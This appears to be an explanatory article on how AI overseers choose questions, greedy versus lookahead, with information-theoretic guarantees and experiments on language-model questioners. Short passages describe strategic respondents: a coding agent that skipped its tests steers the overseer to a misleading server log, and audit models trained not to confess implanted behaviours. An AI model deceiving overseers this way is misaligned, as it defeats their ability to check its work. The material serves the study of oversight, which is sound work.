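# Greedy and Planned Questioning in AI Oversight

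## What is the difference between greedy and planned questioning?

People who oversee AI systems often have to judge claims they could not have worked out themselves. They can question the system that made a claim, but time and attention limit how many questions they can ask. Greedy questioning means asking, at each step, the question expected to reveal the most immediately. Planned questioning means choosing a question partly for what it makes possible later.

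*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a small example. A language model has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. The organizer has only a fixed number of rounds of questions, too few to check every session. Lee is listed as both keynote speaker and panelist, so the organizer asks whether Lee can attend both sessions. To answer, the model has to cite both schedule entries. If they show a half-hour keynote starting at 10:00 and a panel starting at 10:15, the organizer knows the claim is false without reviewing the rest of the schedule.

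The organizer might have asked about Lee because that entry looked the most suspicious, because the answer would show where to look next, or because Lee was drawn at random. The question is the same each time, but the method of choosing it matters when the questioner (whoever chooses the questions) faces a respondent (whoever answers them) with something to hide.

### Who chooses the questions in AI oversight

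In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version in which the judge asks no questions. In its example, two systems debate where to go on holiday, one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters choose the line of argument, and the judge only picks the winner. Later experiments change the judge's role. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges can question the debaters in every round and decide when to stop. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives the judge a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's stance or argument.

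In consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues introduced this setup as a baseline for evaluating debate. The judge chooses all the questions and decides when to end the session, and nobody else is present to point out what the consultant has left out.

Cross-examination seeks commitments that the questioner can check against each other or against evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a form of it that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed for debates between AI systems. A dishonest debater might call a proposition true in one line of argument and false in another. To prevent this, either debater may erase the opponent's memory of the debate, ask it to commit to whether the proposition is true, and bring the answer back into the main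 debate. The opposing debater, not the judge, chooses these questions.

An audit is an investigation of a model, through conversation and other tools, for hidden or unwanted behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for auditors to practise on, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Their investigator is a language model that writes its own messages, follows up over many turns and, after producing 25,000 tokens of text, offers ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Other audits leave the investigator fewer choices. Petri, an auditing agent that Sheshadri and colleagues also tried, expands written seed instructions into conversations, so whoever writes the seeds has already made some of the choices. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) restricts the auditor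 further, instructing it to continue the scenario as the seed implies and not to try to steer the model under test.

### How much a question is worth

To compare ways of choosing questions, one needs a measure of what a question brings. The usual one comes from statistics. A hypothesis is one of the possible states of affairs that the questioner is trying to tell apart, for example which of 14 behaviours a model has. The prior is the probability that the questioner gives to each hypothesis before asking. Entropy measures how uncertain the questioner is, in bits:

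$$H = \sum_h p(h)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(h)}$$

Entropy is zero when the questioner is sure which hypothesis is true, and highest when all hypotheses are equally likely. Eight equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 3 bits, one for each yes-or-no question needed to find the right one if every question halves the remaining hypotheses.

Each answer changes the probabilities and therefore the entropy. The expected information gain of a question is the average reduction in entropy that the questioner predicts, weighting each possible answer by its probability. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use this measure to choose questions for language models. For a question $q$ with possible answers $a$, it is

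$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(\text{before}) - \sum_a p(a \mid q)\,H(\text{after answer } a)$$

The eight equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 3 bits. A question that splits them four and four leaves four candidates whatever the answer, which reduces the entropy to 2 bits, a gain of 1 bit. A question that singles out one hypothesis ("Is it number five?") gains less on average. The answer is yes one time in eight, which leaves no uncertainty, but otherwise seven candidates remain, with an entropy of about 2.81 bits. The average remaining entropy is 7/8 × 2.81 ≈ 2.46 bits, so the average gain is only about 0.54 bits.

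Nelson, Meder and Jones show in *Towards a theory of heuristic and optimal planning for sequential information search* that when each hypothesis fully determines the answer to a question, the question's expected gain equals the entropy of its answer. As a shortcut, the questioner can therefore ask the question whose answer is least predictable.

That rule fails when the answer would be uncertain even to someone who knew the truth. The gain is then the entropy of the answer minus the entropy that would remain if the hypothesis were known. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers for a game of guessing a famous person. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, 0.17 of which would remain if the person were known, so the gain is 0.80. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal?" has an entropy of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would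 remain, so the gain is only 0.01. Vague questions to an AI system can likewise produce answers that surprise the overseer but don't help distinguish between the hypotheses.

The chance of a correct guess is another sensible measure, besides bits. Nelson and colleagues point out that the even split and the one-against-seven question are equally good if the questioner must guess after a single question. Both raise the chance of a correct guess from one in eight to one in four. The extra information from the even split helps only if the questioner can ask another question.

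### Greedy questioning

A greedy questioner computes or estimates the expected gain of every available question, asks the one with the highest, updates its probabilities based on the answer, and repeats. Psychologists and statisticians also call this stepwise or myopic selection. Choudhury and colleagues use this approach. In their method, a language model lists hypotheses that fit the answers so far, proposes a varied set of candidate questions, and estimates the answer to each question under each hypothesis. The program then asks the question with the highest estimated gain.

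Greedy questioning is flexible, since each answer can completely change the next question. But when choosing a question, it doesn't account for what that question makes possible afterwards.

A greedy judge can also decide when to stop by looking only one round ahead. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Under that rule, a greedy judge should continue only if it expects to gain more than 0.05 bits from the next round.

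### Three kinds of plan

The word "planning" covers three practices that have little in common beyond not being greedy.

Lookahead scores a question by simulating the answers it might receive and the further questions that could follow each answer. It still adapts, because the questioner can run the simulation again after every real answer. Nelson and colleagues define a fixed-depth version, in which the questioner evaluates a whole tree of two or three questions as if it were one question with many possible answers. The drawback is the amount of computation required. In *CA-BED* (2026), a lookahead method for conversations, computation grows exponentially with depth. With five candidate questions and two possible answers to each, looking one step ahead creates ten branches and looking three steps ahead creates a thousand, though storing and reusing the model's probability estimates avoids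 much of the computation.

A prepared sequence is a list of questions in a set order, which the questioner asks whatever the answers turn out to be. Early questions can still prepare later ones, because the author of the list thought about the order. But the list cannot react, which is why Choudhury and colleagues consider a set of questions written up front inadequate for tasks like diagnosis or tutoring. (A tree written out in advance, with a different next question for each answer, does react and belongs with lookahead.)

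A questioner can fix its selection rule before seeing any answers and still not know which questions it will ask, because the rule may be random. In Zhang and colleagues' scheduling example, before any dialogue, the organizer lists every requirement that the schedule must meet, then draws one at random in each round and checks it against the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, at least one of the *J* requirements fails, so each draw has at least a 1/*J* probability of exposing the conflict, whatever the model answers. A check like this, drawn from a fixed list and with a known chance of exposing a false claim, is a reference check. It can be slow, since with 50 requirements and a single conflict, one draw finds the conflict 2% of the time, and 50 independent draws find it about 64% of the time.

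Evidence for one of these practices is therefore not evidence for the others. Lookahead is meant to get more information from the same number of questions. A random rule usually yields less information per question than a well-aimed choice, but the respondent cannot lower the chance of detection through its answers.

### How an uninformative question can come first

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a coding agent ran its tests before reporting that a program works. The agent worked on one of four servers, and a test run would have left an entry only in that server's log. The agent has no memory of the session, but it can look up one record per question, and it truthfully reports what it finds. The overseer can ask two questions and thinks the tests are equally likely to have run or not.

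The overseer first asks which server the job used. The agent looks it up and answers that it was the third. This is no evidence about whether the tests were run, so the overseer gains 0 bits. The overseer then asks whether the third server's log shows a test run, and the agent answers that it does not. This settles the question and gains the overseer a full bit, but only because the first answer identified which server's log to check.

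A greedy questioner would instead start by asking whether the first server's log shows a test run. This question has an expected gain of about 0.14 bits, because there is a one-in-eight chance of a yes, which would settle everything. The greedy questioner prefers it to the planned first question, which has an expected gain of zero. After a no, the greedy questioner asks about the second server's log. Together, the two log questions have an expected gain of 0.31 bits, compared with 1 bit for the planned pair.

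Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, tested this mechanism in a simulated diagnosis game. There are 32 possible diseases and three possible contexts. Each context makes a different block of eight tests informative, and one further test reveals the context but nothing about the disease. A two-step questioner values a test $x$ as

$$Q_2(x) = \mathrm{EIG}(x) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'} \mathrm{EIG}(x' \mid \text{result of } x)\right]$$

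where $\gamma$ sets how much a later gain counts. For the context test the first term is zero and the second is positive. They trained one small language model on immediate gain alone and another on a reward that also counted the following step. The second learned to open with the context test. This put it behind after one test, when the evidence it had gathered identified 3.1% of cases against 5.2% for the greedy model, but after five tests it had reached 75.0% against 30.2%. The result comes from a single training run of each model, in a game built so that planning would pay. It confirms that the mechanism is real and learnable, and leaves open how often an overseer's questions have this structure.

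In less contrived games the difference can be slight. Nelson and colleagues construct a guessing game with eight characters and a fixed list of permitted questions. The greedy opening, an even four-four split, takes 3.25 questions on average, while a three-five split takes 3.125, because after the even split the only questions left for the next step divide the remaining characters unevenly. Greedy selection is therefore close to the best strategy in this game, and under certain conditions there are proven limits on how much worse it can do.

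### Honest and strategic respondents

All these calculations assume the questioner knows how answers depend on the truth. This is reasonable with an honest respondent, because the answer to a given question depends only on the truth. But a strategic respondent's answers, or its choice of what to hide, also depend on how the questioner selects questions.

In the server example, suppose the agent does remember skipping the tests and wants to conceal it, and some other job left a test entry in the second server's log. The opening question that made the plan work now lets the agent choose which log the overseer asks about. If the agent expects this follow-up, it will say that it used the second server. The overseer then asks the planned second question, receives a true answer, and wrongly concludes that the agent ran the tests.

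The formulas fail when the relation between the truth and the respondent's answers changes with the questioner's method. A gain calculated for an honest respondent may then be a poor estimate of how much information the question actually provides. Lying alone does not cause this problem, because if a respondent reversed every yes and no, and the questioner knew it, the answers would be as informative as truthful ones.

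A respondent can be strategic without lying. *Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) studies both the ordinary game of Twenty Questions, where the hidden item is picked at random, and a version where an adversary picks the item to make the search as long as possible and must then answer every question truthfully. In the adversarial version, the best questioning strategy is generally randomized, because an adversary who can predict the order of the questions can pick an item that takes longer to find. Zhang and colleagues give the respondent more freedom. Their model can adapt each answer to everything that has happened so far, and its answers can influence which questions the human asks next.

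Economists have found a similar complication in test design. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) summarizes work by Deb and Stewart (2018) on an examiner who sets a series of tasks for someone whose hidden actions can affect the results. Under one condition, the examiner should still set the most informative task, but when that condition doesn't hold, a less informative task is sometimes better.

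Real models do not always fall clearly on one side of this distinction. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their 56 models not to confess, using prompts that an automated attacker had devised to extract confessions. The models' denials therefore depend partly on how that attacker chose its questions, not only on the truth. But the models adapted during training, before any auditor questioned them, and a model can carry such habits into a conversation without predicting what its current questioner will do next.

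## When is the most informative next question nearly the best one?

With an honest respondent, each answer depends only on the truth and on chance, so a complete questioning strategy forms a decision tree. The first question is the root, each possible answer is a branch to another question, and each path ends where the questioner stops. A greedy questioner builds this tree from the root down, choosing each question without considering the ones that could follow. A planner with unlimited computing power would compare whole trees and use the best one.

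The number of trees makes this impractical. With only ten yes-or-no questions available and three to ask, there are already more than three million trees. An efficient algorithm is also unlikely to exist. *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* (Hyafil and Rivest, 1976) showed that the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it and that none exists unless P = NP. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) notes that it is NP-hard even to approximate the best tree to within a factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

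Overseers can compute the best tree only in small problems, so it matters how much they lose by being greedy. Sometimes the loss is tiny. Garey and Graham (1974), in *Performance Bounds on the Splitting Algorithm for Binary Testing*, give an example with four hypotheses, whose probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and three permitted questions: "Is it 1 or 2?", "Is it 1 or 4?" and "Is it 4?" The greedy questioner opens with "Is it 1 or 4?", which splits the probability evenly and gains one bit, and always needs one more question to identify the hypothesis. Opening with "Is it 4?" gains slightly less, 0.97 bits, but ends the search immediately 40% of the time, and the best tree that starts this way needs 1.9 questions on average instead of two.

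### Diminishing returns

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identified a condition under which greedy questioning is provably close to the best tree. Let $f$ measure the value of what the questioner has learned, starting from zero, and let $\psi$ stand for the answers so far. The expected gain of a further question $q$ is

$$\Delta(q \mid \psi) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(\text{after } q) - f(\text{before } q) \mid \psi\right]$$

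The value is adaptive monotone if $\Delta(q \mid \psi) \ge 0$ for every question and every set of answers. In other words, asking one more question never makes things worse on average. It is adaptive submodular if

$$\Delta(q \mid \psi) \ge \Delta(q \mid \psi') \quad \text{whenever } \psi' \text{ contains all the answers in } \psi$$

This is a law of diminishing returns. The expected gain of a question not yet asked can't rise as answers accumulate, whatever those answers are.

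One measure that satisfies both conditions is the total prior probability of the hypotheses the questioner has ruled out, provided that each hypothesis fully determines every answer. Suppose there are eight equally likely hypotheses and the question is "Is it number five?" Asked first, this question rules out 0.22 of the prior probability on average. That gain falls to 0.19 if the questioner has already learned that the true hypothesis is one of numbers five to eight, and to zero if it is one of numbers one to four.

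Information gain in bits need not be adaptive submodular, even in a guessing game with perfectly reliable answers. At the start, "Is it number five?" is worth 0.54 bits. If only numbers five to eight remain, it is worth 0.81 bits, because the answer has become harder to predict. If numbers one to four remain, it is worth nothing. The average of the two later values, 0.41, is lower than 0.54, but adaptive submodularity rules out a rise after any possible answer, not just on average.

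When questions are yes-or-no and answers are reliable, choosing the question that gains the most bits is the same as choosing the one that rules out the most probability, because both are the question that splits the remaining probability most evenly. The guarantees for a questioner who maximizes the probability ruled out therefore also apply to one who maximizes bits. The two criteria can favor different questions when answers are unreliable or when the questioner cares about only part of what the answers reveal.

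### The 63% guarantee

Golovin and Krause proved that if a value is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular, a greedy questioner with $k$ questions gets at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the expected value that the best tree gets with $k$ questions.

The proof compares greedy questioning with the best tree one step at a time. Suppose the greedy questioner has asked some questions and its expected value is still short of the best tree's by a gap $g$. Imagine that it now ran the entire best tree on top of the answers it already has. By monotonicity it would end up with at least the best tree's value on average, so the tree would add at least $g$. The tree has only $k$ questions. By diminishing returns, none of them adds more on average than it would add if the questioner asked it right now, and no question asked right now adds more than the greedy choice. The greedy choice must therefore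 add at least $g/k$ on average. Each greedy question closes at least a fraction $1/k$ of the gap that remains, so after $k$ questions

$$\text{remaining gap} \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{k} \times \text{best value} \le \frac{1}{e} \times \text{best value}$$

With five questions, for example, each question closes at least a fifth of the remaining gap to the best value, so after all five the gap is at most 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of that value.

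The same argument shows that a greedy questioner does better when it has more questions than the planner. With twice as many, it is guaranteed at least 86% of the planner's best value, and with three times as many, 95%. A weaker guarantee holds when the gains are only roughly estimated, as they may be when a language model supplies the probabilities. If the questioner has as many questions as the planner and always picks one whose true gain is at least half the highest available, it still obtains at least 39%. The argument also gives the overseer a way to check, at any point, whether planning is worthwhile. With five questions left, no plan can add more on average than the sum of the five largest gains currently available, so if that sum is small, the order of the questions matters little.

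No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the best value for all problems of this type unless P = NP. But that guarantee can be weaker than it sounds. With eight hypotheses and three questions, the best tree always identifies the true hypothesis by ruling out the other seven. For three questions, the proof guarantees about 70% of that, which would leave about three hypotheses on average instead of one. Greedy halving does as well as the best tree here if the questioner may ask any yes-or-no question. The guarantee is a lower bound for the worst case and doesn't predict how well greedy questioning will do in a typical case.

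Diminishing returns can also hold approximately. Fujii and Sakaue (2019), in *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity*, measure how nearly they hold with a number between 0 and 1, the adaptive submodularity ratio:

$$\gamma = \min_{\psi,\,\pi} \frac{\sum_q \Pr(\pi \text{ asks } q \mid \psi)\,\Delta(q \mid \psi)}{\Delta(\pi \mid \psi)}$$

$\pi$ is any plan within the allowed number of questions. The numerator adds up the gain each of the plan's questions would bring if asked immediately, weighted by the chance that the plan reaches it, and the denominator is the plan's total gain. The greedy guarantee becomes $1 - e^{-\gamma}$. When $\gamma = 1$, the value is adaptive submodular and the guarantee is the familiar 63%. In one of their applications, choosing advertisements one by one to influence customers, they prove that $\gamma$ always exceeds one half, which guarantees at least 39%. When questions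 are worth much more together than separately, $\gamma$ is close to zero, and so is the guarantee.

### The cost of finding the answer

An overseer may want to know how many questions it takes to be certain, rather than how much a fixed number of questions can achieve. The guarantee for this goal is weaker. Let $Q$ be the value at which the questioner is finished, and let $\eta$ be a margin such that any value above $Q - \eta$ already means it is finished. Golovin and Krause first claimed that greedy questioning needs, on average, at most $1 + \ln(Q/\eta)$ times as many questions as the best tree. Nan and Saligrama (2017), in *Comments on the proof of adaptive submodular function minimization*, found an error in the proof. Golovin and Krause then published a weaker bound, the square of the original factor, under stronger conditions.

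Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni (2019), in *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity*, recovered a single logarithm without the stronger conditions, but their bound also grows with the number of available questions. Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, removed that dependence and proved that

$$\text{greedy cost} \le 4\left(1 + \ln\frac{Q}{\eta}\right) \times \text{best cost}$$

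A factor smaller than 4 may be enough, but *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) shows that it can't be as low as 1. In the paper's example, restated here as an audit, an auditor needs to find one instance of a fault. Each of four files contains the fault with a probability of about 0.28, independently of the others. Question *a* covers files 1 and 2, question *b* covers files 3 and 4, and question *c* covers files 1 and 3. Each costs one unit. A fourth question, *d*, always finds an instance but costs 3.6 units.

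At the start, *a*, *b* and *c* are equally likely to succeed, so a greedy auditor may begin with *c* (and a slight change in the costs would force it to). If *c* finds nothing, *a* and *b* each have only one unexamined file left. The greedy auditor's average cost is 2.88 units, 15% more than the 2.50 units for asking *a*, then *b*, then *d*, which is a better order because *a* and *b* don't overlap. A computer search found a larger example in which the greedy auditor's average cost is 30% higher. In these examples $Q = 1$, so the logarithm is zero, and both the original factor and its square would require greedy questioning to be optimal. Since it isn't, the example disproves the squared bound as well as the original.

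For $M$ equally likely hypotheses and reliable answers, the surviving bound has $Q/\eta = M - 1$. With eight hypotheses, it allows greedy questioning to take almost twelve times as many questions as the best tree. A bound that loose is useless, because asking about the hypotheses one at a time would never take more than seven questions, and the best tree needs at least three. With a million hypotheses the factor is about 59, which does rule out checking them one at a time. Al-Thani and colleagues ran the greedy method on real-world identification problems and report that it performed very well against lower limits on the number of questions the best tree would need, so the worst cases don't seem to be typical.

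### When the permitted questions are restricted

Greedy questioning can still do much worse than the best tree within the logarithmic bound, depending on which questions are allowed. If the questioner may ask any yes-or-no question, including arbitrary ones such as "Is it 1, 4 or 7?", greedy questioning needs on average at most one more question than the best tree. Garey and Graham, who credit this result to Claude Shannon, show that when the list of questions is restricted, the ratio of greedy questioning's average to the best tree's can grow without limit.

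In their construction, the hypotheses are strings of binary digits. Suppose the strings have 64 digits and are all equally likely. The questioner may ask whether the string begins with a particular sequence, but only if the sequence's length is a multiple of five or the full 64. It may also ask whether the string ends with a particular sequence of at least six digits.

The greedy questioner starts at the beginning of the string, because a question about the first five digits singles out one string in 32 and so gains more information than a question about the last six, which singles out only one in 64. After about 16 questions, the questioner knows the first five digits and faces the same choice for the next five. By Garey and Graham's formulas, it needs about 206 questions on average.

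A planner starts at the end of the string. Finding the last six digits takes about 32 questions, twice as many as the greedy questioner needs for its first five digits. After that, the planner can ask whether the string ends with a zero followed by the digits it already knows. This splits the remaining strings in half, so each of the other 58 digits takes only one question, for a total of about 90.

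An overseer who can ask a model any question is closer to the unrestricted case, though the model may not be able to answer every question that would split the hypotheses evenly. An auditor with a fixed set of tests is in the restricted case and can benefit from considering how each test would affect the usefulness of later ones.

### Questions that only work together

In the digit example, greedy questioning is slow but eventually finds the answer. When questions are useful only in combination, it can fail to select them at all.

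Let $T$ and $K$ be two independent fair coins. The questioner wants to know $T$ and may ask two questions from this list:

- A reveals $K$.
- B reveals whether $T$ equals $K$.
- C reports $T$ correctly 75% of the time, with a fresh chance of error each time the questioner asks it.

Question A gains 0 bits, because the coins are independent and its answer gives no information about $T$. Question B also gains 0 bits. The coins match half the time whether $T$ is heads or tails, so learning whether they match leaves $T$ at fifty-fifty. Question C leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, a gain of 0.19 bits, so the greedy questioner asks C.

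For the second question the calculation comes out the same way. A and B still gain nothing about $T$, since $K$ remains a fair coin, and asking C again gains 0.14 bits. The greedy questioner asks C twice. With probability 0.625 the two reports agree, and the questioner is then 90% sure of $T$. With probability 0.375 they disagree, and it is back at fifty-fifty. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.625 \times 0.9 + 0.375 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

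This is exactly what a single asking of C would have achieved. A planner asks A and then B and knows $T$ for certain.

Diminishing returns fail here because B is worth 0 bits before A and 1 bit after it. Greedy questioning obtains 0.33 bits of the available 1, well below 63%, and the fraction can be even lower. If C were right only 51% of the time, the greedy questioner would still prefer it to A and B, and would end up 51% accurate. In Fujii and Sakaue's terms, the plan's two questions gain 0 bits separately and 1 bit together, so $\gamma = 0$ and the guaranteed fraction is zero.

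The server example from earlier has a similar structure, with the server's identity in place of $K$. Such cases arise when an answer is hard to interpret without some background fact. The expected information from a fixed set of questions does show diminishing returns if the answers are independent of each other once the truth is known, as repeated reports from C are. A and B don't meet this condition, because someone who knows $T$ can work out either answer from the other.

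Looking two questions ahead is enough to find the right pair in this example, but planning doesn't guarantee a good result in general. Golovin and Krause construct "treasure hunting" problems in which groups of answers jointly encode the location of a prize. They use these problems to show that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient method can guarantee a result anywhere near the best tree's without adaptive submodularity. So when diminishing returns fail badly, neither greedy questioning nor any efficient alternative has such a guarantee.

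### Noisy answers and a remedy

Noise creates a similar problem on a larger scale. Golovin and colleagues analyse it by turning unreliable answers into reliable ones about a larger set of hypotheses. Suppose exactly one of $N$ answers will be wrong, and the questioner doesn't know which. It can replace each hypothesis with $N$ copies, one for each answer that might be wrong. Each copy determines every answer. The questioner only needs to identify which group of copies contains the true one.

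The rule of ruling out as much probability as possible can waste questions, because it gives credit for telling apart possibilities in the same group. In the simplest example, there are $n$ equally likely possibilities, all but the last belong to one group, and each question asks "Is it number $t$?" Asking about the last possibility settles the group in one question. But every question rules out the same amount of probability on average, so the greedy questioner has no reason to ask that one first and may need about $n/2$ questions.

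A correction that measures uncertainty about the groups alone brings back the problem of the two coins. Golovin and colleagues describe a family of cases, one of which has 1,024 groups, each containing two copies, one marked 0 and the other 1. One question reveals the mark. Ten other questions each reveal whether a particular binary digit of the group's number equals the mark. A planner asks for the mark and then the ten digits, and finishes in 11 questions. But on its own, each of these questions reveals nothing about the group, so a greedy questioner ignores them and asks "Is it group 1?", "Is it group 2?" and so on, for about 512 questions on average. Choosing the question that most improves the best guess fails in the same way.

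Their remedy, EC² (equivalence class edge cutting), is still greedy but scores questions differently. It links every two hypotheses that belong to different groups and weights each link by the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts a link when it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses, and EC² selects the question that cuts the most weight on average. Cutting links does have diminishing returns, and a question can score well without changing the probabilities of the groups. If only A and B were available in the coin example, there would be four links between states with different values of $T$, and A would cut three of them, although it reveals nothing about $T$.

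Golovin and colleagues proved that EC² costs at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min}) + 1$ times as much as the best tree, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. Their proof relied on the theorem in which Nan and Saligrama later found the error. Replacing that theorem with the bound of Al-Thani and colleagues gives a factor of $4(1 + 2\ln(1/p_{\min}))$, which is still logarithmic in $1/p_{\min}$ but has a larger constant.

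EC² is guaranteed to reach the right group in a reasonable number of questions, but it isn't guaranteed to do well with only a few. With C back on the list, EC² makes the same mistake as before. Each answer from C rules out some of the copies in which C is wrong or right, which cuts 13/16 of the link weight, compared with 12/16 for A. C also cuts more than A in every later round, so EC² keeps asking C for as long as the rules allow. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) explains that when no combination of questions can remove all doubt, some links remain uncut even after every test, and the guarantee for EC² doesn't carry over directly.

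Experiments suggest that the choice of score matters in practice, though less than in the constructed examples. Golovin and colleagues simulated people choosing between gambles and tried to identify which of four economic theories described their choices. When the choices were noisy, three greedy rules did worse than picking questions at random: ruling out the most probability, improving the decision the most, and asking the question with the least predictable answer. Maximizing information gain did better than random, and a fast approximation of EC² did better still. When the parameters of the theories were also uncertain, information gain did slightly better than the approximation. Maximizing information gain therefore worked reasonably well in a realistic task, even though it has no guarantee.

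A simpler fix for the two-coin example is to score information about $T$ and $K$ together. At the start, A and B then give 1 bit each, while C gives 0.19. The greedy questioner asks one of them, then the other, which still gives a full bit, and so learns $T$. The same change fixes the server example. Asking which server the job used gives 2 bits about the server and the tests together, while asking about the first server's log gives only 0.54.

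This works because the questioner's score includes the right background fact. If the questioner could also ask about ten irrelevant coins, and scored them along with $T$ and $K$, each would give 1 bit, just like A and B, and the greedy questioner would probably use both its questions on coins that don't matter. To choose the score well, the overseer has to know beforehand which facts it will need to interpret later answers, which is already a form of planning.

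## How much does looking ahead help when the respondent is honest?

The guarantees for greedy questioning cover the worst case. Experiments can show how much a questioner usually gains by looking ahead, but nearly all so far have been guessing games with truthful answers. None involves an overseer questioning an AI system about its own conduct, so they apply to oversight only by analogy.

### Games with a fixed list of questions

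Nelson and colleagues use eight cartoon monsters to illustrate their game, in which opening with an even split makes the average game longer. The player may ask about shape, colour or eyes, or about a feature that only one monster has, such as a bow tie. Shape, the greedy opening, splits the monsters four and four, but it overlaps with the other two features, so the best follow-up separates only one monster from the other three. Colour splits them three and five, and asking about eyes then splits the group of five into two and three. Opening with colour instead of shape shortens the average game by about 4%.

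To see how common such games are, Nelson and colleagues generated about a million random ones, with 6 to 18 characters each, and computed the best opening. In the hardest condition, with 18 characters and correlated, unequally common features, the greedy opening was wrong in 10% of games. That share grew with the number of characters, so it is probably higher in games with a hundred. But in the games with independent features, greedy play took, on average, only on the order of a hundredth of a question more than the best play.

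The choice of score can matter too. In another of their examples, an object belongs to one of two categories, one with a prior probability of 70%, and the player has two unreliable tests that can be repeated. Using test A once raises the chance of a correct guess from 70% to 79%. Using test E once leaves it at 70%, because the best guess is the same whatever the result. But if the player can test twice, opening with E raises the chance to 87%, while opening with A raises it to at most 85%. A player who greedily maximizes accuracy therefore opens with A, while one who greedily maximizes bits opens with E and finds the best plan without looking ahead.

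People don't seem to plan much in these games either. Meder, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Stepwise versus globally optimal search in children and adults*, ran two experiments with 52 children aged about 8, 99 children aged about 10, and 101 adults. Finding the most efficient first question in their game required thinking ahead. The children searched as efficiently as the adults, and both groups mostly chose questions for what the next answer would reveal. Human judges and auditors may well do the same unless a protocol requires them to plan.

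### Choosing one question at a time with a language model

Before a program can compute any gain, it has to extract a list of hypotheses and their probabilities from the language model. For example, once the one-step method of Choudhury and colleagues has established that the hidden person is male and was born in the twentieth century, the program asks the model for a varied batch of people who fit. It then asks the model how likely each earlier answer would be if the hidden person were, say, Elvis Presley, and drops any candidate for whom an answer is too unlikely. Candidates from the previous round stay on the list if they fit the latest answer. After removing duplicates, the program gives everyone left the same probability.

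Next, it can show the model this list and ask for questions that would split the list into roughly equal parts. It asks the question with the highest expected gain, records the answer and starts again.

Much of this work goes into keeping the beliefs consistent with the answers. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, often proposed candidates that contradicted earlier answers and became overconfident early. Both faults worsened as the conversation got longer. With the checks in place, and without any lookahead, the method raised the success rate in Twenty Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model for a question. It more than doubled the rate in over half of the setups and never lowered it.

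How much looking ahead helps depends on the model that supplies the beliefs. When Kriz and colleagues ran the same method with a small open model from Google's Gemma family, the method did only modestly better than the model reasoning by itself. In some categories it did worse than the model asking questions without reasoning.

### Passing gain back through simulated conversations

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, gave language models a way to look further ahead, and later tree methods build on theirs. A model proposes several questions. For each one, it sorts the remaining possibilities into those that would produce a yes and those that would produce a no. It then proposes follow-up questions for each group and sorts again, down to a fixed depth. If a share $p$ of the remaining probability falls on yes, the simulated question earns the reward

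$$R = \frac{p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}}{1 + |2p-1|/\lambda}$$

The numerator is the expected gain in bits, and the denominator reduces the reward for uneven splits, more strongly when $\lambda$ is small. The program adds up the rewards along each simulated path and asks the opening question with the highest expected total. Across Twenty Questions, a simplified medical diagnosis task and troubleshooting, Hu and colleagues report an average improvement of 38.1% in success rate over direct prompting.

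*CA-BED* replaces the sorting with probabilities and defines the value of each point in the tree by a recursion:

$$R = \begin{cases} \text{average of } R \text{ over the possible answers} & \text{after a question} \\ \text{highest } R \text{ among the follow-up questions} & \text{after an answer} \\ H(\text{at the start}) - H(\text{now}) & \text{where the simulation stops} \end{cases}$$

The program works from the ends of the tree back to the root, averaging the values of the answers to each question, weighted by their probabilities. In the monster game, one answer to the colour question leaves five monsters. Asking about eyes then leaves either three monsters, worth 3 − 1.58 = 1.42 bits, or two, worth 2 bits. The weighted average is 1.65 bits, and no other follow-up scores higher, so that is the answer's value. The other answer to the colour question leaves three monsters and has a value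 of 2.33 bits. Weighted by the probabilities of its two answers, the colour question is worth 1.91 bits. The shape question is worth only 1.81 bits, so a search two questions deep finds that colour is the better opening question.

The penalty on uneven splits can undo this. With $\lambda = 1$ and the same follow-ups, Hu and colleagues' formula gives shape a total of 1.54 and colour 1.53, so the tree search returns to the greedy opening question.

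*CA-BED* also softens every probability the model supplies. With the paper's settings, a hypothesis that makes the observed answer impossible keeps 0.3 of its weight instead of dropping to zero. The experiments used two games: Twenty Questions with 111 possible items, and 100 murder mysteries with five suspects each. DeepSeek-V3.2 both asked and answered the questions. All the tree methods considered three candidate questions at a time and searched to a depth of two.

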